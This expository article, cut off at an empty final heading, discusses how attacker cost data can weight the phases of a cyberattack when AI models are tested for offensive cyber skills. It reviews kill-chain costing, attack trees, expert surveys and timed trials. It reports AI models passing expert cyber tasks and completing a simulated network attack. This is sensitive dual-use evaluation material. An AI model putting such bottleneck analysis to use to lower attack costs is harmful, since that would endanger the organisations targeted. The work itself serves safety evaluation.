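# Using Cost Data from Real Intrusions to Weight the Phases of a Cyberattack

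## Attack phases, attacker costs and evaluation weights

A cyberattack on an organisation usually happens in stages, which security specialists call phases. The attacker chooses a target, prepares tools, gets into the network, hides there, and then does whatever the attack was for, such as copying documents or shutting down machines. Some phases are quick and cheap, while others can take months of expert work. Since the late 1990s, researchers have tried to quantify these differences, mainly to show defenders where an obstacle would cost an attacker most. In 2025, AI developers began using the same idea to decide how to test AI models for skills that would help an attacker.

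Nobody can test every such skill. The American non-profit MITRE catalogues attackers' known methods in ATT&CK. The October 2026 edition lists 227 techniques and 479 narrower sub-techniques for business networks, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has a suite of 95 narrow cyber tasks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, along with simulated networks for longer attacks. Even a test for every ATT&CK entry would not cover every skill. *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018), which sets out the catalogue's design, calls full coverage "unrealistic" even for defenders, because attackers can carry out each technique in many ways that nobody can list in advance.

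An evaluator has to decide which skills to test and how heavily each result counts in the overall judgement of a model. Existing tests are a poor guide to these choices. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, found that they gave much attention to exploiting software flaws and often overlooked reconnaissance, evasion and persistence (keeping access to a machine over time). Data on what each phase costs real attackers might be a better guide.

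### The seven phases

The best-known model for dividing an attack into phases is the kill chain, which has seven phases in a fixed order. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), of the defence company Lockheed Martin, adapted it from American military targeting doctrine in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*.

Suppose a group wants an engineering company's design files. In *reconnaissance*, it studies the company and works out which employees to approach. In *weaponization*, it packs a malicious program and a means of making it run into something it can send, such as an ordinary-looking document. *Delivery* gets that document to the company, perhaps by email. In *exploitation*, the attacker's code runs, either because of a software flaw or because an employee has let it. *Installation* leaves a lasting foothold on the machine. *Command and control* opens a channel through which the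 group can direct the machine from outside. In the last phase, *actions on objectives*, the group looks for the design files, moves to other machines if it has to, and copies the files out.

The attacker must get through all seven phases, so a defender who blocks any one of them stops that attempt. The phases vary widely in size, though. The last one covers everything an intruder does inside the network after establishing control, including spreading from one machine to another. Critics also say the model focuses too much on malicious software and the network's outer edge, and other versions of the chain have as many as eighteen stages.

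ATT&CK instead divides the same activity into tactics and techniques. Tactics are the attacker's immediate goals, such as obtaining passwords, and techniques are the ways of reaching them. One technique can serve several tactics, and MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that tactics have no fixed order and may not all occur in a single intrusion. The first public version, in May 2015, had 96 techniques under 9 tactics. There are now 15 tactics for business networks, partly because MITRE split "Defense Evasion" in two, according to its April 2026 *Updates*. This makes ATT&CK useful for describing behaviour but awkward for allocating costs. An analyst can divide an attack's cost among seven successive phases, but a day spent on a technique that serves two tactics could count under either.

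Tests of AI models measure skills that are narrower than a phase. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) reproduces a list of offensive capabilities from the testing company Pattern Labs, which includes gathering intelligence, using tools and operational security, meaning the ability to stay hidden during and after an operation. A skill that one phase needs, and that an evaluator can test separately, is a sub-capability of that phase. Tests don't match phases one to one, because several phases can require the same skill. For example, an intruder has to stay hidden both while installing a program and while copying files, so a single stealth score applies to several phases.

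### Cost profiles and weights

A convenient unit of cost is the human-day, one day of work by one person of a stated skill level. An attack's cost profile is the share of its total cost that falls on each phase. The total combines a fixed cost, which the attacker incurs once per campaign, and a marginal cost, which recurs with each additional victim. The distinction matters because attackers reuse what they have built. Hutchins and colleagues argue that an intrusion is economical only with such reuse.

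The figures below are for an invented example in which stealing design files takes 100 human-days. The group can reuse its weaponization work for every victim but has to repeat all the other work in full each time.

| Phase | Days, one company | Share | Days, ten companies | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 15 | 15% | 150 | 23% |
| Weaponization | 40 | 40% | 40 | 6% |
| Delivery | 5 | 5% | 50 | 8% |
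| Exploitation | 5 | 5% | 50 | 8% |
| Installation | 5 | 5% | 50 | 8% |
| Command and control | 10 | 10% | 100 | 16% |
| Actions on objectives | 20 | 20% | 200 | 31% |
| Total | 100 | 100% | 640 | 100% |

Weaponization is the largest cost in an attack on one company and the smallest in a campaign against ten. A cost profile therefore describes a particular kind of operation, and a figure for the cost of weaponization means little without the number of victims it covers.

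A bottleneck is a phase that limits whether, how fast or how often an attack can happen. Studies differ on how to recognise one. Rodriguez and colleagues surveyed Google's security experts and counted a phase as a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of the estimated resources. By that rule, weaponization is a bottleneck in the first attack above but not in the second. A phase that takes few resources can also be a bottleneck if it usually fails.

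A phase's weight determines how much its test results count, or how much testing effort it receives. The simplest rule sets each weight equal to the phase's share of the attacker's costs. Under this rule, a model's weaponization score would make up 40% of its total if the evaluator were concerned about a single careful theft, and 6% if the concern were a campaign.

### How costs came to be attached to phases

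The idea of marking the stages of an attack by difficulty goes back at least to 1998, when Catherine Meadows drew them in different colours. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) explained how to calculate an attack's cost. An attack tree has the attacker's goal at the top and the possible ways of reaching it branching out below, with a cost on each endpoint, or leaf. The goal costs as much as the cheapest branch if the branches are alternatives, or the sum of the branches if the attacker needs all of them.

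In Schneier's example, the cheapest way to open a safe without special equipment is to bribe someone who knows the combination, for $20,000. If the owner pays that person more, so that the bribe rises to $80,000, the cost of the attack rises only to $60,000, because the attacker turns to threats instead. The kill chain has the same structure. Its total cost is the sum of seven phase costs, and the cost of each phase is that of the cheapest way through it. The price of a difficult technique therefore does not indicate the cost of a phase if a cheap substitute exists. Schneier also insisted that an attack tree is useless without knowledge of the attacker, because skill, money and tolerance of risk determine which branches are open.

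The next step was to measure time. McQueen, Boyer and colleagues (2005), in *Time-to-Compromise Model for Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation*, at Idaho National Laboratory, estimated how long an attacker would need to gain control of one machine. Their formula averages over three situations:

T = t₁P₁ + t₂(1 − P₁)(1 − u) + t₃u(1 − P₁)

Here P₁ is the probability that the attacker already has an exploit (a piece of code that takes advantage of a flaw) that works on the machine, and t₁ is the time needed in that case, set at one day. Otherwise, the attacker must find or write an exploit for a known flaw, which takes t₂, or 5.8 days per attempt. This fails with probability u, and the attacker must then wait a time t₃ for a new flaw. In the model, an expert never fails at the second stage, so u is zero. For an expert facing a machine with 19 known flaws, P₁ is about 0.6, and the expected time is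 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 5.8, or about 2.9 days.

*Quantitative Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation Methodology for a Small SCADA Control System* (2006), by the same team, applied such times to a whole attack on an industrial control system. It used five kinds of step, though an attack need not include them all: reconnaissance, breach, penetration, escalation and damage. An expert's quickest route took 5.9 days, with one day for reconnaissance, 2.9 days to break in and two days to prepare the damage. A novice took 90 days to prepare the damage.

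In the most useful result, a security upgrade removed 86% of the system's flaws but raised the estimated time to compromise by only about 3 to 30%, depending on the target and the attacker's skill. Counting flaws therefore suggested a much larger improvement than timing the whole attack did. The rise was small because the attacker's best route ran through the weakest machine, where the number of flaws fell only from 19 to 11, and because the upgrade did not change the time needed for reconnaissance or damage. McQueen and colleagues call these unchanged times "fixed costs", by which they do not mean costs paid once per campaign. The times were partly guesswork, since the team said it lacked reliable data and chose the one-day figure "somewhat arbitrarily".

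In *Security Intelligence*, Cloppert (2009) wrote about the kill chain on a professional blog two years before the paper with Hutchins and Amin appeared. That paper has no cost figures, but its argument is about cost. It describes three attempts on Lockheed Martin in March 2009. The third used a software flaw unknown to both the vendor and the defenders, which is normally an expensive advantage. It failed because the group had reused other parts of its earlier attempts, and the defenders recognised them. To get through, the attackers would have had to bear the cost of redoing the phases they had been reusing. Hutchins and colleagues left the modelling of attackers' costs and benefits to later research.

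In *Breaking the cyber kill chain by modelling resource costs*, Haga, Meland and Sindre (2020) give each of the seven kill chain phases its own tree of resources, with a price range and a confidence rating on every leaf. In their worked example, an attack on a ship's electronic chart system, delivery was a significant cost because the system had no network connection and the attacker had to get aboard or bribe an insider. They concede that figures specific to an attacker are often best guesses.

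### From defence to the testing of AI

In work from Google DeepMind, Rodriguez and colleagues argue that the main danger of advanced AI in this field is a collapse in the cost of attacks. They say complex attacks have been limited to well-resourced groups because some phases were slow, expensive or dependent on rare skill, and that automation could remove this barrier. They propose to track the change much as economists track inflation, by re-estimating the cost of a "basket" of typical attacks as models improve. To fill the basket, they drew on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and selected seven types of attack. They then looked for the bottlenecks in each type and chose 50 challenges to match them.

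The model they tested, Gemini 2.0 Flash, solved 11 of the 50. It succeeded in 40% of attempts at operational security, 30% at developing malicious software, 11% at gathering information and 6% at exploiting flaws. A plain average of those four rates is 22%. If exploitation gets 70% of the weight and the others get 10% each, the average is about 12%. If operational security gets the 70% instead, it is about 33%. The choice of weights needs evidence behind it because it can make the same model look nearly three times as capable.

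The scores are now far out of date. In 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of the UK institute's expert-level tasks, according to Digital Watch. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first AI system to complete all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. The phase-by-phase approach is still in use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses an attack chain adapted from the DeepMind paper, and *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) assigns each phase a probability of success.

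All this assumes that help from AI matters most in the phases that are costly to humans. The DeepMind paper argues for this assumption but does not test it. It is plausible, because if an expert needs months to find an unknown flaw, AI could save far more time there than on a job that takes an hour. Some expert judgement also supports it. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) reports that experts saw limited room for AI to help attackers gain higher privileges on a machine, because they put the chance of success without AI at 70%.

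The same experts gave a very different answer about moving from one machine to another inside a network. They thought this was hard because of how defenders divide up their networks, a barrier they believed AI could not overcome at any level of skill. If they were right, AI can make little difference even in a costly phase. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* takes nearly the opposite view and marks this movement as a bottleneck where AI help is especially consequential. The success of Mythos Preview in the 32-step simulation makes the strong form of the experts' position harder to defend, although the UK institute describes its test networks as vulnerable.

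Figures for single phases also may not combine into an accurate estimate for a whole attack. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* multiplies its phase probabilities for one type of attack and gets a 0.084 chance of completing the whole chain. Its estimate from evidence on complete chains is 0.60, about seven times as high, and the paper does not resolve the discrepancy.

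## Time, skill, money and detection risk as measures of cost

Human-days measure only part of an attack's cost. A phase that takes few human-days may still require a rare expert or a large payment, or carry a high risk of detection, and each of these keeps out different attackers.

### Time and skill

Measuring time requires two figures. Elapsed time is the number of calendar days from the start of a phase to its end, and labour is the number of human-days worked in that period. Five people who finish a job in four days use 20 human-days, while someone who spends an hour a day watching an automated scan for 16 days uses only two.

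Human-days can be added across phases, but elapsed times can be added only when each phase starts after the previous one ends. If a group prepares its tools while it is still studying the target, preparing them faster may not make the attack happen any sooner.

The skill cost of a phase is the lowest level of ability needed to complete it, which makes skill a threshold. If nobody in a group can find a new flaw in a well-tested program, another year of work by the same people may not produce one. The modelling tool in *Breaking the cyber kill chain by modelling resource costs* treats skill this way. It adds up the money and time an attack needs and compares the totals with what each type of attacker has available, but it does not add up skill. If any single resource requires more ability than an attacker has, on a four-step scale from "none" to "adept", the tool rules that attacker out. Haga,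 Meland and Sindre added such rules after finding that an attack's total cost and an attacker's assumed wealth were a poor guide to who would carry it out.

In a rival view, skill is just more time. *Talking a different Language* (Derbyshire, Green and Hutchison, 2021) divides an attacker's costs into time, finance and risk, with no separate category for skill. Derbyshire's doctoral thesis, *Anticipating Adversary Cost* (2022), gives the fullest account of the research. Derbyshire first reviewed reports of five real attacks, which suggested that time and money were the main costs. Six senior security professionals who simulate attacks for a living then broke into a two-machine test network while Derbyshire asked what each step would cost in a real attack. They used "experience" and "time" almost interchangeably, and all six thought the time spent acquiring knowledge was the main cost.

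The two views fit different planning periods. Derbyshire suggests, as an illustration, that learning to write exploits might take between two or three months and a year. A group planning years ahead has time for this, but a group that must strike next month does not. In intermediate cases, unskilled work can replace skilled work, but very inefficiently. In the model by McQueen and colleagues, for example, one expert day spent preparing the damage was equivalent to 45 novice days. Before converting skill into time, an analyst has to know whether any such rate exists for the phase being measured.

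Learning also makes it harder to divide costs between phases, because the same knowledge can serve several of them. In Derbyshire's method, the analyst estimates each phase in full, then removes duplicated costs before calculating the total for the attack. The phase estimates can therefore add up to more than that total.

### Money and detection risk

Cash spending is what the attacker pays others, for example for servers, software, equipment or bribes. The group's own labour is a separate cost, even if an analyst later expresses both in dollars. A contractor's fee counts as cash, so the contractor's days should not also count as labour.

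Detection risk is the chance that defenders catch the attacker, multiplied by what the attacker would then lose:

detection risk = p × L

Here p is the probability of detection during the phase and L is the value of the tools, access and cover lost. The national-security site Lawfare lists what a victim can do after discovering an intrusion, including cancelling stolen credentials, fixing the flaw and removing the malicious software. L is small if the attacker can replace what was lost within a day, and large if the flaw took a year to find or if detection reveals the attacker's identity.

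Expected loss is the chance of losing a tool multiplied by the tool's cost. It is $50,000 for both a 1% chance of losing a $5 million tool and a 50% chance of losing a $100,000 tool. But a group that owns only one $5 million tool may fear the first risk much more.

All six of Derbyshire's participants treated risk as the most important cost. They said they would spend extra time and money, up to the limit of their resources, to make detection or failure less likely. For instance, they would slow their scans or write their own tools because defenders recognise the common ones. The sample was tiny, though the answers had begun to repeat by the second interview. A more serious limitation is that the participants were professional testers imagining themselves as criminals on a network with no defences. One thought less experienced attackers would be less careful.

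If real attackers behave as the participants said they would, their recorded time and spending already include what they put into avoiding detection. An analyst who adds the full risk of a careless attack to the time spent on a careful one counts the same cost twice. The total should include only the risk that remains after the precautions. Derbyshire's method avoids double counting by not assigning risk a separate figure. It starts with a fully cautious attacker and reduces specific time and money estimates for a bolder one.

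### One intrusion under each measure

In the hypothetical intrusion below, a group steals documents from a company. The group spends two months reading public material and waiting for a good moment, has a specialist build the tools, and pays an insider to deliver them. Each percentage is the chance of detection in a phase if the attack reaches that phase.

| Phase | Elapsed days | Human-days | Minimum skill | Cash | Detection risk |
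|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 60 | 15 | None | $2,000 | 2% × $50,000 = $1,000 |
| Weaponization | 20 | 20 | Adept | $10,000 | 1% × $20,000 = $200 |
| Delivery | 5 | 10 | Minimal | $40,000 | 20% × $100,000 = $20,000 |
| Actions on objectives | 40 | 30 | Operational | $5,000 | 25% × $200,000 = $50,000 |

The phases rank in a different order on each of the four measures. Reconnaissance takes the longest but needs no technical skill. Weaponization needs the most skill and carries almost no detection risk, because the work happens away from the victim's network. Delivery is the quickest phase and costs the most money.

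### What a human-day is worth

A single cost profile requires a common unit, usually money. Rodriguez and colleagues surveyed Google's security experts and collected human-days and direct expenses separately. They then converted the human-days to dollars using a salary of $500,000 a year, which is $2,000 a day over 250 working days.

At this rate, labour and cash in the invented intrusion total $207,000. Actions on objectives is the largest phase, at 31% of the total, followed by delivery at 29%. If the group pays salaries of $50,000, a human-day costs $200 and the total falls to $72,000. Delivery then accounts for 58% and actions on objectives for only 15%. The work is the same in both cases, so a profile in dollars partly reflects the wages the analyst assumes.

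A flat rate also gives a day of reading public websites the same value as a day of specialist work. Separate rates for each skill level would fix that, but they would still be valid only if the group could hire as many people as it wanted at those rates. A criminal group can't advertise openly and has to trust whoever it recruits, and an intelligence agency may have a fixed number of cleared staff, so salary is a poor measure of what an extra day of the right person's time would be worth to them.

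Economists call that value the shadow price, meaning the gain from one more unit of a scarce resource. Suppose the group in the table repeats its theft against many companies, and each theft earns $100,000 after every expense except the specialist's time. The only specialist works 200 days a year, which is enough for ten thefts at 20 days each. One more specialist day would allow a twentieth of another theft, so the day's shadow price is $5,000, or two and a half times the $2,000 rate.

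The other staff have 450 days a year for the last phase, enough for 15 thefts at 30 days each. Ten thefts use only 300 of those days, so the shadow price of an extra day of their time is zero. If the group had more specialist time, the first 100 extra days would be worth $5,000 each. After that, the other staff would be fully occupied and further specialist days would add nothing. A shadow price therefore holds only for a particular group at a particular moment, and an outsider would need to know the group's staffing and earnings to calculate it.

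### The work-averse attacker

Criminals who attack large numbers of ordinary computers use surprisingly few of the flaws open to them. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, cite evidence that attacks on the web involved about 100 of 50,000 known flaws. They explain this by the high fixed cost of building an exploit and the very low cost of keeping it working. An attacker with a working exploit does best to go on using it until enough machines have been patched to make a new one worthwhile. The model gives the waiting time as:

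T* = (1/δ) log[C/r − (δ/(λ + δ))(θ′ − θ)N]

C is the cost of building the new exploit, r the revenue per machine and N the number of target machines. The existing exploits work on a share θ of those machines, and the new one raises the share to θ′. Machines are patched at rate λ, and δ measures how strongly the attacker prefers money now to money later. The attacker waits longer if the exploit costs more, and less time if it adds more machines. A second exploit for the same version of a program adds none, so θ′ − θ is zero and the attacker has little reason to build it.

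Allodi and colleagues tested the model on records from the security company Symantec, which covered more than a million machines for up to three years. For pairs of successive attacks on similar machines, they checked whether the second attack used the same flaw as the first. Even when the attacks were 1,000 days apart, about 20% still used the same exploit. *The Work-Averse Attacker Model* (Allodi and Massacci, 2015), an earlier version of the work, put an exploit's typical life at two years.

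Attackers also generally used only one exploit per software version, as the model predicts. The exception was a pair of flaws in Internet Explorer 7. Attackers used exploits for both, which supports the model because the code for one was largely a rearrangement of the code for the other, so the cost of building the second exploit, C, was close to zero. Anything else that brought C close to zero, including AI, should weaken the reason for waiting in the same way.

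The evidence for the mechanism is indirect, because nobody observed what the exploits cost. Allodi and colleagues used a standard rating of each flaw's complexity as a proxy for cost. When the second flaw was easy to exploit, the pair of attacks reached about 37% fewer machines, which fits the prediction that a less costly exploit is worthwhile even with fewer potential victims. But the regression behind that figure explained only about 13% of the variation in the number of machines attacked. The data also date from 2013, and the model leaves out attackers who pick a few valuable targets.

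Allodi and colleagues also consider that the delay may arise because only a handful of people can write working exploits and those people are already fully occupied. They think this fits poorly with the competitive underground markets in which many sellers trade exploits, but they could not rule it out. Making exploits cheaper to develop would shorten the delay if development cost causes it, but if a scarcity of experts does, cutting the price of servers or ordinary labour would change little, and the relevant cost would be the experts' shadow price.

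Attackers may spend most of a two-year gap between exploits earning money from the old one, so the gap does not mean that an exploit takes two years to build.

### Speed, intensity and control

Attackers who care about a particular target face a different trade-off. Maschmeyer argues in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021) that operations meant to disrupt or damage an opponent's systems cannot be fast, intense and well controlled at once. Speed depends on the time from the start of an operation to its effects. Intensity combines the severity of the effects with the number of targets, and control covers both the systems the attackers have entered and the resulting effects.

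Speed, intensity and control all depend on staying hidden. A faster operation leaves less time to study the target, which makes mistakes and discovery more likely. A more intense one usually needs access to more systems, so more victims have a chance to notice it. Better control requires longer preparation and often a smaller scale. In Maschmeyer's account, attackers can maximise at most two of the three. The trilemma thus links two of the cost measures, since cutting elapsed time tends to raise detection risk.

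Maschmeyer tested the theory on five operations against Ukraine that researchers attribute to Russia. Sabotage of the 2014 election systems took three months to prepare, but the attackers missed a safeguard and the disruption was over within 20 hours. A 2015 attack on the power grid took 19 months and caused an outage that lasted up to six hours. A more ambitious grid attack in 2016 took 31 months, only partly worked, and was over in 75 minutes. NotPetya, a destructive program released in 2017, took six months and had the widest reach but also caused collateral damage.

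These cases support the claim that speed involves trade-offs. They are less clear about the benefits of extra time, since the longest preparation produced the shortest disruption on the list. This is consistent with Maschmeyer's theory, because the 2016 attack also aimed at the most severe effects, but a handful of operations in one conflict is not enough to separate the influence of preparation time from that of intended severity.

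The months also measure only elapsed time, so they do not show how many people were working. Some delays may come from the attacker's organisation. According to an article in the defence publication War on the Rocks, operations by US Cyber Command, the American military's cyber force, take weeks or months because the command inherited a patient intelligence culture, even though the technology would allow it to move faster. If so, elapsed time partly reflects habit, and a better tool would not necessarily shorten it.

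Maschmeyer also concludes that the trilemma limits what cyber operations can achieve for states. Healey (2022) objected that this conclusion ignores several key factors, and Maschmeyer (2022) replied that cyber operations become less effective as a state's goals become more important and urgent. Their dispute is mainly about strategic value, so the trade-off matters for measuring costs even if Healey is right.

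### Matching the measure to the question

Who can attack depends mainly on thresholds. An attacker needs enough skill for the hardest phase and enough cash for the payments that nobody in the group can replace with work. How often a group can attack depends on the human-days that each further victim requires, especially from its scarcest people, and for mass attackers also on the resources needed to replace exploits that no longer work. How fast it can attack depends on the elapsed time of the phases that cannot overlap. Detection risk reflects how quietly it can attack, and an evaluator can measure that risk only if the test includes defenders who might notice.

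If an AI system took over all the weaponization work in the invented intrusion, groups without a specialist could carry out the attack, because the remaining phases need only operational skill. The original group could go from 10 thefts a year to 15, which would use up all of its other staff's working days. If it already built its tools during the two months of reconnaissance, its first theft would not happen sooner. Its chance of getting caught would hardly change, since almost all of the detection risk lies in delivery and in the work inside the victim's network.

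## Expert estimates and timed trials of attack phases

Attackers don't publish records of how long their work takes. One substitute is to ask experts what each phase would take, and another is to time people or AI models as they attack a test system. Expert estimates can cover a whole historical attack, but they rest on judgement. Timed trials measure real work, but they usually cover only part of an attack on a small system.

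### Building a phase's cost from its resources

*Breaking the cyber kill chain by modelling resource costs*, by Haga, Meland and Sindre, presents the most explicit estimation method, the Resource Cost Model, which gives each attack phase a tree of resources. The attacker needs every resource in the tree, but only one of the alternative ways of getting each. A resource can be a skill, a physical object, software or data, a small item such as a password, or an action such as bribing someone. Each alternative has a price range and a confidence rating from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the evidence for the range is exhaustive and the price varies little.

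In the ship-navigation example, an attacker needs four resources for reconnaissance: documentation for the electronic chart system, a working unit to study, information about the equipment on board, and knowledge of the system's weaknesses. The working unit can be hardware, which costs $10,000 to $30,000, or much cheaper software that simulates it.

The model expresses the total cost of an attack as a range:

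minimum = Σ αᵢ  maximum = Σ βᵢ

Here αᵢ is the lowest price of the cheapest alternative for resource i, and βᵢ is the highest price of the most expensive one. Both sums run over every resource in all seven phases. If the simulation software cost $500, the working unit would add $500 to the minimum and $30,000 to the maximum. The same choice comes up in the delivery phase, and the two choices together account for most of the gap between the example's minimum and maximum.

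A wide range can therefore reflect the attacker's choices as well as uncertainty about prices. Haga, Meland and Sindre see this as an advantage, because a cheap route may be less stealthy and the range then covers both reckless and careful attackers. But it also makes a cost profile harder to calculate. If the other reconnaissance resources cost $5,000 and the other six phases together cost $25,000, reconnaissance accounts for 18% of the total cost with the software and 58% with the most expensive hardware.

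The model also gives the whole estimate a confidence rating:

C = Π φⱼ

φⱼ is the average confidence of the alternatives for resource j, and the product again runs over every resource. Each new resource multiplies C by a number that is almost always below 1, so C falls as the list grows. Four resources rated 0.9 give 0.66. An attack with four such resources in each of the seven phases gets 0.05.

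Haga, Meland and Sindre consider this natural, since an attacker who has to acquire many things faces more uncertainty. If the ratings are probabilities and the errors are independent, the product is the chance that every estimate is right. But it is a poor guide to the accuracy of the total cost, because independent errors partly cancel in a sum. If 28 resources cost about $1,000 each, with a typical error of $300, the total is $28,000 with a typical error of about $1,600, or 6%. An analyst can also lower C by splitting one resource into two, without any change in the evidence. The team says C is mainly useful for comparing attacks, but the comparison is fair only if the analyst has broken down both attacks in equal detail.

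The team estimated the prices in the ship example themselves. The example is loosely based on an attack that other researchers demonstrated in cooperation with the Royal Norwegian Navy without publishing its costs. Eight security professionals tried an early version of the tool, and seven found it hard to tell a resource from a resource alternative. That trial tested the tool's usability and did not compare its totals with the cost of a real attack. The team recommends the method for specific attacks that need few resources, and advises against it where an attacker has many different ways in.

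### The survey of Google experts

Rodriguez and colleagues borrowed this method's division into phases and its use of ranges, and applied them to 13 real attacks. They wanted to check a list of likely bottlenecks they had already drawn up from the records of Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. They chose attacks since 2010 that had caused, or could have caused, catastrophic loss of life, major economic damage or state-level espionage. Two were attacks on critical infrastructure, three were destructive or ransomware attacks, four were espionage operations and four were large data breaches.

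Ten of Google's offensive security experts estimated what it would take to repeat these attacks. They assumed that the attacker was a Google security expert of median skill, working without AI. For each phase, they read a detailed description of what the original attackers had done and achieved. They gave separate ranges for the human-days and for direct expenses such as equipment, and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. They also estimated the least that a sophisticated attacker would need, so that the researchers would not have to assume that an attacker would repeat the original attackers' mistakes.

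Each expert assessed two attacks, giving two estimates for seven of the attacks and one for the other six. When two experts assessed the same attack, each read the other's figures and reasoning and could then revise their own. For attacks with only one estimate, a second expert commented anonymously.

The table gives the researchers' averages in dollars, using the $500,000 salary and the 10% rule for bottlenecks. The second column gives the paper's number for each phase, which appears to be how many attacks had that phase as a bottleneck. The last column converts the dollar figures back to human-days at $2,000 a day.

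| Phase | Attacks where it was a bottleneck | Average share | Average cost | Human-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | 9 | 35.94% | $206,700 | 103 |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19.20% | $44,800 | 22 |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 17.60% | $525,000 | 263 |
| Actions on objectives, without SolarWinds | 4 | 11.00% | $16,500 | 8 |
| Exploitation | 4 | 9.82% | $19,300 | 10 |
| Delivery | 4 | 8.30% | $15,800 | 8 |
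| Command and control | 3 | 6.40% | $17,300 | 9 |
| Installation | 2 | 3.20% | $8,300 | 4 |

The experts thus attributed more than half of the average attack's cost to the first two phases, before anything reaches the victim. Bottlenecks were spread more evenly across the phases in the data breaches than in the other attacks.

### What the averages cover

Rodriguez and colleagues describe their figures as averages over the attacks in which a phase was a bottleneck, but this can't be true of the percentages. Under the 10% rule, a phase takes at least 10% of the cost of every attack in which it is a bottleneck, so its average over those attacks can't be below 10%. Four of the seven percentages are below 10%. The seven also add up to 100.46%, close to the 100% expected if each is an average over all 13 attacks. The excess probably comes from rounding.

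If this inference is right, weaponization's average share of the cost, 35.94%, understates its share in the attacks where it was a bottleneck. Over 13 attacks, that average implies a total of 467 percentage points. The four attacks in which weaponization was not a bottleneck can have contributed at most 40 of these, so it must have averaged between 47% and 52% of the cost in the other nine. The same calculation for reconnaissance gives between 27% and 36% in the seven attacks where it was a bottleneck.

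The figures for SolarWinds, a 2020 espionage operation that reached its victims through a software supplier's updates, are stranger. With it, actions on objectives average 17.60%, and without it they average 11.00%. If these are averages over 13 and 12 attacks, the share in SolarWinds alone was:

13 × 17.60 − 12 × 11.00 = 96.8%

If they were averages over five and four bottleneck attacks, the share would be 44%. Neither share appears in the paper. The first follows from the reading that fits the other percentages, but it leaves only about 3% for the other six phases of an operation that had to get into a supplier's product before it could reach anyone else. The experts may have judged the work inside the victims' networks to be that large, or the published averages may contain a mistake or mix two methods.

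The dollar figures may well be averages over bottleneck attacks, as the text suggests. If so, the estimate for actions on objectives in SolarWinds was about $2.6 million, or 1,280 human-days. If the averages cover all 13 attacks, the estimate was $6.6 million.

This one estimate also determines which phase looks most expensive. Averaging shares weights every attack equally, while summing dollars gives expensive attacks more weight. If the dollar figures are bottleneck averages, multiplying each by its number of attacks gives a total of about $5 million. Actions on objectives account for 52% of this and weaponization for 37%. Without SolarWinds, weaponization rises to about three-quarters and actions on objectives fall below 3%. These sums are approximate because they leave out spending on phases below the 10% line.

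The average shares are the better guide for an evaluator who wants to know what a typical serious attack requires. They are also more stable, since removing SolarWinds would raise weaponization to about 39% and reconnaissance to about 21% without changing their order.

The assumed salary may not affect the shares. According to the paper, the researchers multiplied the human-days by a salary and then calculated percentages. If they did only that, the salary cancels out, but they do not explain how they accounted for the direct expenses.

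### How far to trust the panel

Twenty estimates from ten colleagues are a weak basis for percentages with two decimal places. For six of the attacks, the figures reflect one person's judgement plus a colleague's comments. Rodriguez and colleagues publish averages without the experts' ranges or confidence ratings, so a reader can't tell whether two people assessing the same attack differed by 10% or by a factor of ten. They also write that the dollar figures come from the "initial" human-day estimates, so it is unclear whether the review step changed anything.

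Another problem is that the panelists all worked at Google and the attacker they imagined was a colleague. Someone with the skills of a Google security engineer may find it fairly easy to write an exploit and harder to bribe an insider or deceive one over the phone. The reverse could be true for a criminal group, whose cost profile would then differ even for an identical attack.

The choice of cases probably raises the estimate for weaponization. Several of these attacks became famous partly because their tools were unusual, whereas a gang that rents ordinary ransomware spends little on making its own. Hindsight has the opposite effect, because the experts were estimating the cost of repeating a plan they knew had worked. Their figures may leave out targets that the original attackers studied and dropped, or tools that never worked properly, and this work belongs mostly to reconnaissance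 and weaponization. Nobody knows which bias is larger, so the survey is better evidence for the order of the top two phases than for the size of the gap between them.

### Timing student attackers

Trials avoid some of these problems because they record work as it happens. Jonsson and Olovsson (1997) looked for earlier attempts to describe intrusions in numbers and found very little. Their paper, *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior*, uses data from experiments at Chalmers University in Sweden. A companion paper, *Security intrusion process* (1997), describes one experiment in which undergraduates agreed to attack a distributed computer system while the researchers continuously recorded what they did.

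Based on the records, an attacker appeared to go through three phases. In the learning phase, the attacker knows too little to succeed except by luck. In the standard attack phase, the attacker applies known methods, and breaches become much more likely. In the innovative phase, the attacker must find new methods, and success becomes rare again. These phases track the attacker's experience rather than the progress of an intrusion, so they do not match the phases of the kill chain. A student could go through all three without getting past the exploitation of a single machine.

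The most useful finding concerns the standard phase, where the times between breaches followed an exponential distribution. The chance of a breach within time t is then:

P = 1 − e^(−t/m)

where m is the average time between breaches. If m were four hours, to take an invented figure, the chance of a breach in the next hour would be 22%, whether the attacker had just started or had already been trying all day. The times would also vary widely. About one breach in 20 would take more than 12 hours, three times the average.

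A single timed attempt is therefore a poor estimate of the average time such work takes. Even the mean of ten attempts would typically be off by about 32%. An evaluator who times one expert on each phase and ranks the phases by the results could easily get the order wrong.

Jonsson and Olovsson report this pattern only for the standard phase. Their result doesn't support using the same formula for inventive work, such as finding a new flaw, which accounts for much of the cost of weaponization. The students also had permission to attack, so they had no reason to spend time avoiding arrest, which the professional testers in Derbyshire's interviews considered a major part of an attacker's effort.

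### A simulated company network

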